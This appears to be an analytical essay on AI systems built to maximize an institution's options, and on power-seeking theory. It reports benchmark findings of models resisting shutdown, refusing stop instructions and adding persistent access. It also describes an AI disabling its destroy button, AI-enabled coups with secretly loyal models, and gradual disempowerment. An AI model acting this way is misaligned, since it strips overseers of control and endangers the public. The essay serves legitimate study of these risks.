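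Surveillance alone can give a state as much control as total obedience would. If a ministry knows which villages will do the opposite of what it says, it can get the crop it wants by ordering them to plant the other one. The villagers are still disobedient, but their disobedience no longer limits what the ministry can bring about.

Standardization works by making people respond to the same order in the same way. An order to plant maize may fail in a village whose soil or land customs the ministry doesn't understand, and uniform farms would remove that uncertainty. An option-maximizing AI would make villages respond alike but let the ministry direct each one separately. If all the villages had to plant the same one of two crops, the ministry would have only two possible outcomes, or 1 bit.

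In the last row of the table, however, the ministry has about 1.49 bits per village if disobedient villages choose at random among the other seven crops. A skilled population that often disobeys can therefore be worth more to a state than an obedient one with few skills. Education could raise the state's score even if it made people harder to control, although the AI would still prefer a population both skilled and obedient.

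This argument is an inference from the formula. The pendulum experiment similarly treated another agent's movements as noise, but no published study appears to have tested an option-maximizing AI on a population, even a simulated one.

### Scott on legible societies

Real states have pursued something similar. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argues that governments tried to make societies "legible", meaning easy to record, count and manage from the centre. They introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps of who owned which land. These made it easier to collect taxes and conscript soldiers, and later to provide welfare and vaccinations. Such records could also help a state kill people. In 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived, which was useful to the German occupiers who deported them. Measured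 by empowerment, the map would be a gain in control, whatever its purpose.

Scott is mainly concerned with large schemes that failed. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and at first grew well. Later generations of trees often produced 20–30% less wood, because the foresters had removed plants, animals and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. In the 1970s Tanzania moved millions of people into planned villages, often by force, and farming suffered because officials ignored what farmers knew about their land.

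These cases suggest that making a society more predictable can destroy knowledge it needs to be productive. In the village example, if a ministry enforced obedience for a generation, there might be nobody left who remembered how to grow the other six crops. A far-sighted AI with a good model of farming would account for this. An AI that used recorded compliance as a proxy for empowerment would not, and compliance is much easier to measure than local knowledge.

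### Surveillance and censorship with AI

States already use AI to watch their populations. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied purchases of facial-recognition technology by Chinese local governments. Police bought more of it after local unrest, and places that had bought more later had fewer protests than would otherwise be expected. This is stronger evidence than a count of cameras because it links the technology to people's later behavior.

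There are also examples outside China. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester whom police had located in the Moscow metro, apparently with facial recognition. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iran was using facial recognition and drones to enforce its rules on women's dress.

Language models extend surveillance to what people write. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. The request is not evidence that anyone built the system. Earlier that year TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset for a language model that flags sensitive posts. Its 133,000 examples included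 complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. A language model can recognize hints and jokes that a list of banned words would miss.

As with lobbying, people chose the aims in all of these cases. An option-maximizing AI might not censor everything. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. Applying the formula would lead to a similar policy, because organized crowds can change what happens, while a government can use complaints to learn what people think and predict their behavior more easily.

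Fear makes the information that states collect about their citizens less reliable. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people under repressive governments hide their real opinions, which is one reason the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the governments that fell. An AI that could infer those opinions from messages, purchases and movements would weaken the protection people get from hiding them, especially in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work or cooperation.

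## Options as the final goal compared with power as a means

An AI with an ordinary goal such as profit might seek power, as governments and companies have long sought territory, market share and friendly regulators. In this instrumental power-seeking, power is only a means, so the agent gives it up whenever that serves its goal better. An option-maximizing AI has no further goal to weigh against its principal's options. This could make it more dangerous in three ways: it might never have enough options, it might refuse to give any up, and it would be certain to seek power, whereas other agents only tend to.

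### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known argument that agents tend to seek power is mathematical. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They defined POWER, the measure behind the maze experiments, as follows:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

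Here the average is over many possible reward functions. R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V(s) is the total reward a perfect agent would collect from that state onwards. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

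Suppose an AI can either shut down for good, or keep running and then settle permanently into one of three lines of work. These four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 1, in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, or three-quarters, one of the lines of work has the reward of 10, so a far-sighted AI does best to keep running.

To define "most reward functions" in their theorems, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each action. They prove that at least as many versions favour the action with more options as favour the other one. They acknowledge that this count does not measure how likely a developer is to choose any particular version.

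The proof needs a symmetry. After some relabelling of states, the futures that follow one action must include a copy of the futures that follow the other. In the example, shutdown is a single permanent state and each line of work is another, so the copy is easy to find. For an agent that discounts later rewards, the copy has to match step by step, which few environments allow. For an agent that maximizes only its average reward in the long run, the copy has to match only in the places where the agent could end up. Many environments meet that condition, and such agents tend to avoid shutdown in them. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, because the game-over screen is one end state among thousands.

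Even a perfect agent does not always seek POWER. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to a position with three possible end states and a POWER of 3/4, and a second route leads to a position with only two of those end states and a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the second route is better two-thirds of the time, because for those rewards the first is a detour. An option-maximizing AI would always take the first route, even when it is a detour.

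The theorems cover agents that act perfectly and see everything relevant, which no trained AI does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later result by Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimize reward. In the 2019 paper, the claim that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense is an unproven conjecture.

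### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support fears of catastrophe. A person can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but so would other people's welfare and the rule of law, which Thorstad also values for themselves. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that they would tend to avoid shutdown.

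Thorstad also objects to the counting. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her would behave terribly if those two values were swapped. But this is little evidence of how the person will behave, because they could not easily have had the swapped values. Likewise, training does not assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues partly agree, because designers try to choose good reward functions, but suspect that it is hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

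This objection is convincing against anyone who predicts an AI's behaviour from the theorems alone. It is much weaker when applied to an option-maximizing AI, because one can identify that AI's goal without counting reward functions. The bank example would apply only if the developer had also given the AI some scruples.

Another objection applies differently when options are the goal. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering a big enough Dreamland, so developers could neutralize a dangerous AI by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict its attitude to shutdown. But an AI that maximized empowerment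 and counted every state separately would enter. A Dreamland with 1,024 states to choose from gives it 10 bits of empowerment, unless its designers merge the trivial states, as with the bakery's bag designs.

### A ranking that does not depend on the goal

Tarsney asks what can be predicted about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. Here, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position is better in every direction, as it might be with more money, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The choice is harder to predict when each position offers something the other lacks.

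Suppose an industry body is about to adopt one of four technical standards. A firm can buy a committee seat that lets it veto one standard, which leaves the other three equally likely. For the same price it can run a campaign that gives any one standard a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The example uses the numbers from Tarsney's proof, with four outcomes.

| | Veto one standard | Promote one standard |
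|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for a firm that can use all standards but one | 100% | 83% |
| Chance of success for a firm that can use only one | 33% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure (ζ = 2) | −1.17 | 0 |

A firm should buy the veto if it is easy to please and run the campaign if it is hard to please. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

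An empowerment objective stipulates a complete ranking of choices, so the AI buys the veto even for a firm that can use only one standard and would do better with the campaign. The goal-based measure ranks the two in the opposite order here. The choice of horizon can matter as much as the choice of measure. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which empowerment depends on whether the AI looks an even or an odd number of steps ahead, and does not converge as the horizon grows. An option-maximizing AI would therefore be more predictable than an agent with unknown goals, but only to someone who knew exactly how its developers had specified the formula.

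Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an AI had a good chance of near-total control, taking it would serve most goals unless the downsides were very large. The agent's particular goal matters much more in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other pursuits. Making options the final goal should therefore change an AI's behaviour most when the available gains are moderate, and least when complete control is within reach.

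### Does an option-maximizing AI know when to stop?

Suppose a firm has $10 million and can spend it all on a company that will probably return only $6 million. A profit-maximizing AI would not buy the company, because the firm would probably lose $4 million. An option-maximizing AI compares what the firm could do with the company and what it could do with the cash. If the firm can buy one independent yes-or-no choice (one bit) elsewhere for every $2 million, the cash is worth 5 bits and the expected return is worth 3. The AI therefore buys the company if it also brings more than two such choices. Three factories that the firm could run or close independently would be enough, and the firm would in effect have paid $4 million for them.

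The option-maximizing AI does have a stopping point here, since it would refuse a company with only one factory. It also cannot keep making losing deals, because the firm would run out of money. A profit-maximizing AI sets no limit on the firm's total size, since it will take every profitable deal it can find. Replacing profit with options as the goal changes which deals the AI makes more than how large it tries to make the firm.

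The contrast is much sharper with a limited goal. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose freely among k permanent end states has a POWER of k/(k + 1).

| End states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

An agent with eight end states can gain at most about 0.11 by adding more, so a small loss or risk would be enough to deter it. Empowerment has no such ceiling, and the tenth doubling of end states adds as much as the first. An AI whose only task is to book a conference venue will soon have all the power it can use, whereas an option-maximizing AI in the same job would keep seeking more.

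### The helper that would not land

The clearest evidence that maximizing options can interfere with using them comes from the video game Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft with three thrusters and tries to land it between two flags. Du and colleagues gave players an AI copilot that could override their controls but could not see where the flags were. The copilot was rewarded both for successful landings and for the same quick substitute for empowerment used on the grid, which here was the spread of the craft's final positions.

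Twenty people each flew 50 rounds with a copilot whose reward gave a small weight to empowerment and 50 with one whose reward left it out. They landed 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second. The first copilot slowed the craft and kept it steady, which gave the players somewhat less sideways control but made the craft easier to steer overall. When Du and colleagues made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing was the goal of the game, but it lowered the copilot's score because a craft on the ground can reach fewer places than one in the air.

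Paying a dividend is the corporate equivalent of landing. If the firm in the acquisition example pays its $10 million to shareholders, it loses 5 bits of empowerment and gains none in return. An AI that maximized only the firm's options would never recommend the payment. Shareholders may still do well for a long time without dividends. Berkshire Hathaway paid none for more than half a century under Warren Buffett, and its owners grew rich because they could sell their shares to other people. But buyers pay for shares because they expect that someone will eventually be able to take money out of the firm. If an AI could guarantee that nobody ever would, the firm could control enormous resources and still be worth very little to its owners.

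The same reluctance would extend to any commitment that removes more options than it creates. A drug company has to choose a few compounds to develop, and a government that signs a peace treaty gives up the option of attacking. An option-maximizing AI would put off commitments like these unless they led to more options later, as a treaty that opened a border to trade might.

### Officials and managers who enlarge their institutions

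People also enlarge institutions beyond what their owners want. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that senior officials try to maximize their bureau's budget, because their pay, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The bureau knows its costs better than the legislature does and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the first clinic in a region is worth $10 million to the public, each further clinic is worth $1 million less than the one before, and every clinic costs $6 million. The fifth is the last one worth its cost. But nine clinics together are worth $54 million, which is also what they cost, so a legislature that has to choose between nine and none has no reason to refuse.

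The evidence for Niskanen's theory that officials maximize their budgets is mixed. Studies collected by André Blais and Stéphane Dion in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) found that officials usually asked for larger budgets, but that larger budgets seemed to do little for their salaries. Patrick Dunleavy argued in the same year that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office close to ministers and are glad to hand large routine operations to someone else. That fits what happened in Britain, which began moving most of its civil servants into separate agencies in 1988. Niskanen later accepted that officials care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like, which brings the theory closer to option-maximizing.

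Michael Jensen made a similar argument about companies in 1986. Free cash flow is the money left over once a company has funded every project worth its cost. Shareholders want that money, but managers gain power, and often pay, from running a larger company, so Jensen expected managers to keep it and invest it badly. His main example was the US oil industry, which had a lot of cash after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration when returns were poor, and some bought unrelated businesses. Mobil, for instance, bought the Montgomery Ward department stores.

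Later research supports part of this. In a 1994 paper, Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits, which gave them cash without improving their investment prospects. They reported that managers mostly kept the money in the company instead of returning it to shareholders. The sample was small, but in a larger 1999 study Jarrad Harford found that companies with a lot of spare cash were more likely to make acquisitions, and that these tended to reduce the company's value.

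Other findings suggest that many managers don't mainly want empires. Tim Opler and colleagues found, also in 1999, that companies with unusually large cash holdings spent only a little more than others on investment and acquisitions. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied firms after US states passed laws that protected managers from hostile takeovers. The protected managers built fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones and paid their workers more. Managers who mainly wanted empires should have used this freedom to expand. In their 2003 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers would rather have a quiet life.

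Fatigue, dislike of conflict and interests outside work limit how far human managers pursue growth, but they would not hold back an AI whose only objective is to maximize options. Jensen's theory may therefore describe such an AI better than it describes most managers. The human record is still useful because it shows that owners and legislatures can fail for years to notice or stop an institution that is growing for its own sake.

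### Do the two kinds of AI converge over long horizons?

In a 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that the distinction between ends and means matters less as an agent looks further ahead. Almost any goal for the distant future requires knowledge, wealth and influence first, so an agent that wants only options should begin with much the same plan as an agent that wants something else. Cannell sees this as a reason to build AI that empowers people. The essay also counts corporations and other organizations as agents.

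The acquisition example supports part of this argument. If the firm avoided the $4 million loss and invested that money at 7% a year, it would have about $118 million after 50 years, enough to buy 59 yes-or-no choices at the same price. An AI that measured the firm's options only at that date would refuse the deal unless the acquired company brought more than 59 choices that would still be available then. In practice, it would turn down the same deals as a profit-maximizing AI.

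Cannell also cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant tried to increase the number of places another agent could reach. The assistant blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel, where there was less room to move, when it planned only a short way ahead, but let the agent through to a large reward at the end when it planned further. One could defend the lunar copilot on similar grounds, since hovering is short-sighted if the fuel will run out, and a crew that lands safely can do many other things afterwards.

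But a crew that lands gets its later options back, whereas a firm that pays a dividend no longer has the money. One of the first comments on Cannell's essay made the general point that an AI that empowered a person would want that person to accumulate resources and never spend them. Charlie Steiner had also raised this point. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving over spending, and suggested making the AI value the near future more or using learned human values for short-term decisions. Either change would make the AI less of an option maximizer.

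The convergence therefore lasts only until an ordinary agent has accumulated enough resources. If one charitable foundation planned to build a hospital in 30 years and another only wanted to be able to build one, they could make identical investments for 29 years, and then only the first would build. This similarity is a problem for safety because it may make it very hard to tell from an AI's words or actions what it ultimately wants, as Cannell accepts for AI in general. Good conduct while the AI is gathering resources would be weak evidence of what it will do with them.

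The same commenter raised a second problem, which is that an AI could empower someone either by giving them money or by making them hungrier for power so that they earned more themselves. It is unclear how the formula could be used to distinguish the good method from the bad one. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself than to change the person. This reply is weaker when the AI serves a company, because companies regularly replace their managers. An option-maximizing AI that advised on appointments could favour candidates who disliked paying dividends, which would take almost no effort and might preserve the firm's options for decades.

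### How often ordinary agents seek power

An AI with an empowerment objective would seek options by definition, but training an AI to have that objective might not succeed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. An AI trained to expand a firm's options could similarly end up pursuing something that accompanied those options in training, such as signing contracts.

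How often agents with ordinary goals seek power is an empirical question. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven AI models routine work as administrators of a Linux computer, such as setting up secure logins or finding the process using the most computing power. They defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needed. For example, it would count as power-seeking if a model set up secure logins and also added its own key so that it could always get back in.

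Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. After a statistical correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model was above 1.6%. The Gemini figure may be too high, because the model often started later tasks in the queue without being asked, apparently out of confusion. When the researchers told the same model to gain extra privileges and persist despite termination signals, the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is the benchmark's closest test of an AI assigned power as a goal, and it suggests that the goal makes a large difference. However, the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions, and it is not directly comparable with the per-task rates because each run consisted of ten tasks.

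Some details fit the idea of power as a means. Models misbehaved more when they were struggling, at a rate of 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20, although Gemini's confusion may explain part of this. A threat to terminate models that failed too many tests did not raise the overall rate, which was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to fix earlier failures, and openly stated that it did so to stay above the pass mark.

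Azarm and colleagues separately scored whether models obeyed an instruction to stop. Partway through some runs, the model received a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. However, the alert arrived as an ordinary user message, and Opus treated it as an attempt at manipulation by someone who had stolen the code. A careful human administrator might have done the same. The refusals are better evidence that such models can be hard to interrupt than that they seek power.

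The low rates also offer only limited reassurance. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared and assumed that the rest were harmless too. No task lasted more than 25 turns, so agents had little time to benefit from accumulating control, and the models date from 2025 and early 2026. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reported much higher figures from tests that put agents under pressure to protect themselves, for example by asking them to hand their work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a wide range is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable agent will protect itself to about the same degree whatever its training.

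Neither benchmark was designed to separate power as a means from power as an end. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer, because it varies how useful the suspect behaviour is for the task and whether the honest way to finish it is blocked. An agent that seeks power as a means should stop seeking it when it no longer helps with the task, while an option-maximizing AI should take the extra access anyway.

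## Power held for an institution compared with power held by the AI

An option-maximizing AI gathers power that belongs, at least formally, to the firm or state it serves. Most research on power-seeking AI concerns a rogue AI, which gathers money, access or influence for its own use. Either kind of AI could leave everyone else with less power. The two cases differ in who has a reason to stop the AI, who resists it, who ends up in control, and whether anyone can switch it off.

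### Owners who gain from the AI's power

Suppose an AI that runs a wholesale business secretly moves $5 million a year into accounts that only it can use. The owner should be willing to pay nearly $5 million a year for a monitoring system that would catch it. Suppose instead that the AI earns the business $5 million a year by tying up the suppliers of the firm's rivals, which costs the rivals $8 million a year. A monitoring system that stopped this would cost the owner $5 million a year on top of its price. The second scheme does more damage, but nobody with access to the AI's records has a financial reason to look for it.

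Much practical work on AI safety assumes something like the case where the AI gathers power for itself. The developer reads the AI's reasoning, limits its permissions and keeps the ability to shut it down, because the developer stands to lose if the AI misbehaves. When the AI gathers power for its owner, the person who can shut it down also benefits from what it gains.

An AI that gathers power for its owner can also get the owner's help. The law generally doesn't let software own property or sign contracts in its own right, so a rogue AI would have to steal money or earn it under a false name. A firm can give its AI a budget, sign the contracts it drafts and defend them in court. A government can help even more, because police and soldiers usually carry out orders that look lawful without asking who wrote them.

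Outsiders may not know that this is happening. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI systems that companies use internally, describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's newest system with a few trusted researchers. Without proper oversight, the group, which knows the most about what the AI can do, could begin to use it to consolidate power.

But owners have things to lose, which makes them easier to deter than a rogue AI. If the supplier scheme carried a one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine, the expected fine would be $6 million, and the owner would do better to stop it. The same threat would have no effect on a rogue AI unless a court could take away something it valued. However, fines deter owners only if outsiders detect such schemes often enough. If the AI hid the scheme well enough to cut the chance of a fine to one in ten, the expected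 fine would be $3 million and the scheme would be profitable again.

Owners also rarely all agree. Minority shareholders, compliance staff and employees may object to what an AI does for their company, and some will talk to journalists or regulators. This check weakens as the AI replaces employees.

### Rivals, courts and voters

People have long experience of resisting firms and states. The US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. A series of European coalitions fought Napoleon and eventually defeated him. Nobody has comparable experience of resisting a rogue AI, which has no head office or directors for authorities to investigate.

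Almost everyone, including its owner, would oppose a rogue AI once they knew about it, but opposition to an institution is usually divided. A dominant firm has shareholders and employees who share in its success, and a government that seizes a neighbour's port may become more popular at home.

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, expects people who have power today to try very hard to keep it. In democracies, these people include voters, civil society and the media. The expectation holds only if they can tell what is going on, and Hadshar lists several reasons they might not be able to. For example, AI advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them, or a company could run a personalized lobbying campaign for each member of Congress.

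Opponents also need time to act. According to Hadshar, no company earns as much as 1% of world output. If a company with a 1% share grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3%, it would take about 20 years to match the rest of the world combined and about 40 to reach 99% of the total. That leaves time for several elections and a long antitrust case. If the company doubled in size every year instead, it would match the rest of the world in about seven years. Hadshar considers this route speculative, and the company would have to keep its lead in AI throughout.

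If several institutions had option-maximizing AIs of similar strength, they might hold each other back, as the two well-matched pendulums did. They might also race for power because of the security dilemma. Hadshar warns that even talking about the danger could start a race, because people who think everyone else is trying to consolidate power may try to seize it first.

A balance of power among institutions also does little to protect anyone who isn't one of them. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria avoided fighting over Poland by dividing it among themselves. Firms or states with equally capable AIs could reach similar bargains at the expense of customers, citizens or smaller countries. A rogue AI might join such a bargain too, but it would first have to persuade others to recognize it.

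### Seizures of power from inside

Treating a state as a single agent leaves out who within it gives the orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

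At present, anyone who attempts a coup needs other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Robots that obeyed the head of state instead of the law would remove that obstacle. Protest would also lose much of its force, because the new rulers could replace strikers with AI.

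The loyalty could also be secret. If most of an AI company's researchers were AI systems, its head could tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces were using systems that secretly served one person. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI could also hack into military robots, or develop weapons without human engineers who might report them. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of the way.

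How an option-maximizing AI would treat a coup depends on whose acts count as the state's. Suppose a president can propose any one of eight laws, and parliament has a probability of ½ of blocking whichever one the president picks.

| Whose acts count as the state's | With parliament | After the president closes parliament |
|---|---|---|
| The president's alone | 1.5 bits | 3 bits |
| Those of president and parliament together | 3 bits | 3 bits |

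In the first row, parliament is part of the environment and obstructs the state, as the unpredictable regulator obstructed the firm. An AI using this definition would have a reason to help close parliament even if the president had never considered it. In the second row, the state can already pass any of the eight laws, so a coup adds no options. The AI's objective then gives it no reason to start a coup or to prevent one.

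A regime that came to power this way could be hard to remove. Human supporters may change sides, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI. It also points out that better surveillance could help catch coup plotters. That depends on who runs the surveillance, since a head of state planning a coup would already control much of it.

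No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup in this way. Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups and that no single AI project may ever get far enough ahead. Armies will presumably be cautious about weapons that could turn on them, although a war or an arms race could make them less cautious.

Would-be dictators also have to trust the AI. Most people would oppose the plan, so the plotters could not ask many of them to check the AI's work. If the AI had hidden goals, the plotters might hand the country to it. Hadshar suggests that fear of this outcome could deter some of them. If so, progress in making AI reliably obedient would make a rogue AI less likely but would also remove a reason not to attempt a coup.

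### Institutions that no longer need people

People can also lose control of an institution without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible forms of influence, but a state also needs workers to tax, soldiers willing to fight, and officials willing to carry out orders. If AI can replace all these people, the state has less reason to look after its population and less to fear from it.

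For example, a government might collect $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A school programme that costs $5 billion a year and raises wages by 10% brings in another $8 billion, so it pays for itself. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes, and taxes on wages bring in only $20 billion, the same programme brings in $2 billion. The government may still run the schools because voters want them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

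Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 paper by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is, so strong institutions may survive when a government loses a financial reason to serve its citizens. However, oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, so they are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

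An option-maximizing AI would have a direct reason to replace people with obedient machines. In the village example, skilled villagers who often disobeyed gave the ministry 1,487 bits. Machines that could grow any of the eight crops on command would give it 3 bits per village, or 3,000 in total, and the AI would no longer have a reason to educate the villagers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, and states that rely on people to fall behind states that rely on AI. People might stay well off for a long time through investments or public benefits while they lost influence. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Public benefits would also make people depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

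Critics object that somebody still owns the firms and leads the governments. If the AI obeys these people, they can change its instructions when they see they are losing control. A small number of people would then rule. If the AI ignores its instructions, it is an ordinary rogue AI. On this view, gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger.

Kulveit and colleagues expect leaders to keep their formal authority but to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Something similar has happened to monarchs. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or where the money goes. The comparison also supports the critics, because British monarchs knew they were losing power. Parliament's army fought Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.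 If the comparison holds, leaders would resist, and an AI that took their power anyway would look much more like a rogue AI.

The critics' argument is weaker against an option-maximizing AI, because it serves the firm or state rather than whoever leads it. A chief executive who limits the AI's role may reduce what the firm can do. If the developer counts every contract in the firm's name as an official act, including those the AI signs by itself, the AI could keep serving the firm while pushing out everyone who works there. Counting only acts that human officers choose would give the AI a reason to keep those officers in charge.

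### When only the AI can run the system

An institution may have little real control even if its officers make every formal decision. Suppose a logistics firm can choose between 1,024 delivery plans with its AI, which gives it 10 bits of choice. Nobody else understands the system that the AI has built, so without the AI the firm could manage only four plans, or 2 bits. If the AI began to refuse all but 16 of the plans, the firm would have 4 bits, which is still more than it would have without the AI. The firm would therefore do better to keep the AI, and the AI would in effect decide what the firm could do.

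Before the AI refuses anything, the formula assigns the firm the full 10 bits, because it measures what the firm can achieve while the AI cooperates. The figure would be the same if the firm could replace the AI in an afternoon. The 2 bits that remain without the AI better indicate how much power the firm holds independently.

Heitzig and Potham describe how an AI could get into this position by accident. An AI that does research to help someone may make discoveries that only the AI can understand, so its power grows faster than the person's. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the person also gains. I think it is a problem for an institution, because the AI's goals matter more as the institution becomes more dependent on it.

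People can depend on an AI without permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Leaders already depend on experts whose work they don't understand. Presidents can't service a nuclear submarine, but they can replace the engineers who do. Similarly, a firm that can move its work to a rival supplier's AI has much more control than one that would need two years to rebuild its systems.

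An institution could not tell from an AI's good behaviour whether the AI was gathering power for the institution or for itself, because a rogue AI would have reason to act loyal while it needed the institution's money and legal protection. By the time the AI refused a request, the institution might have no alternative to it.

### Pausing and destroying the AI

Heitzig and Potham use their goal-based measure of power to analyse a simple case in which an AI maximizes one person's power and can decide whether that person is able to switch it off. The person has y bits of power while the AI is running and a smaller amount, x bits, when it is not. The AI can connect or disconnect two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each connected button gives the person another yes-or-no choice, which adds one bit.

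The AI expects to spend a share p of its time paused if the pause button works. It therefore compares one extra bit at every step with the loss of y − x bits during the pauses. When x and y are large, Heitzig and Potham find that it should leave the pause button connected if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1

where γ, the weight on later steps, is slightly below 1. If the person has 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99, this allows pauses in up to about one step in ten. A numerical calculation in the paper puts the limit at about one in eleven.

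The AI is much less willing to accept the destroy button, because destruction permanently ends its help. With the same numbers and a pause in one step out of twenty, Heitzig and Potham's approximation implies that the AI would connect the destroy button only if it expected the person to press it in fewer than about one step in a thousand. They conclude that for most combinations of these numbers, the AI disables the destroy button but allows a pause, unless pauses are too frequent or its help is too valuable.

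The condition for allowing a pause may be too optimistic. In the paper's main text, a person with I bits of power contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξηI), where ξ and η set how strongly the AI avoids leaving people with little power. The proof uses I^(−ξη) instead, which makes the loss of several bits look much less serious. With the main text's penalty, the condition becomes

p < (2^(ξη) − 1) / (γ × (2^(ξη(y − x)) − 1))

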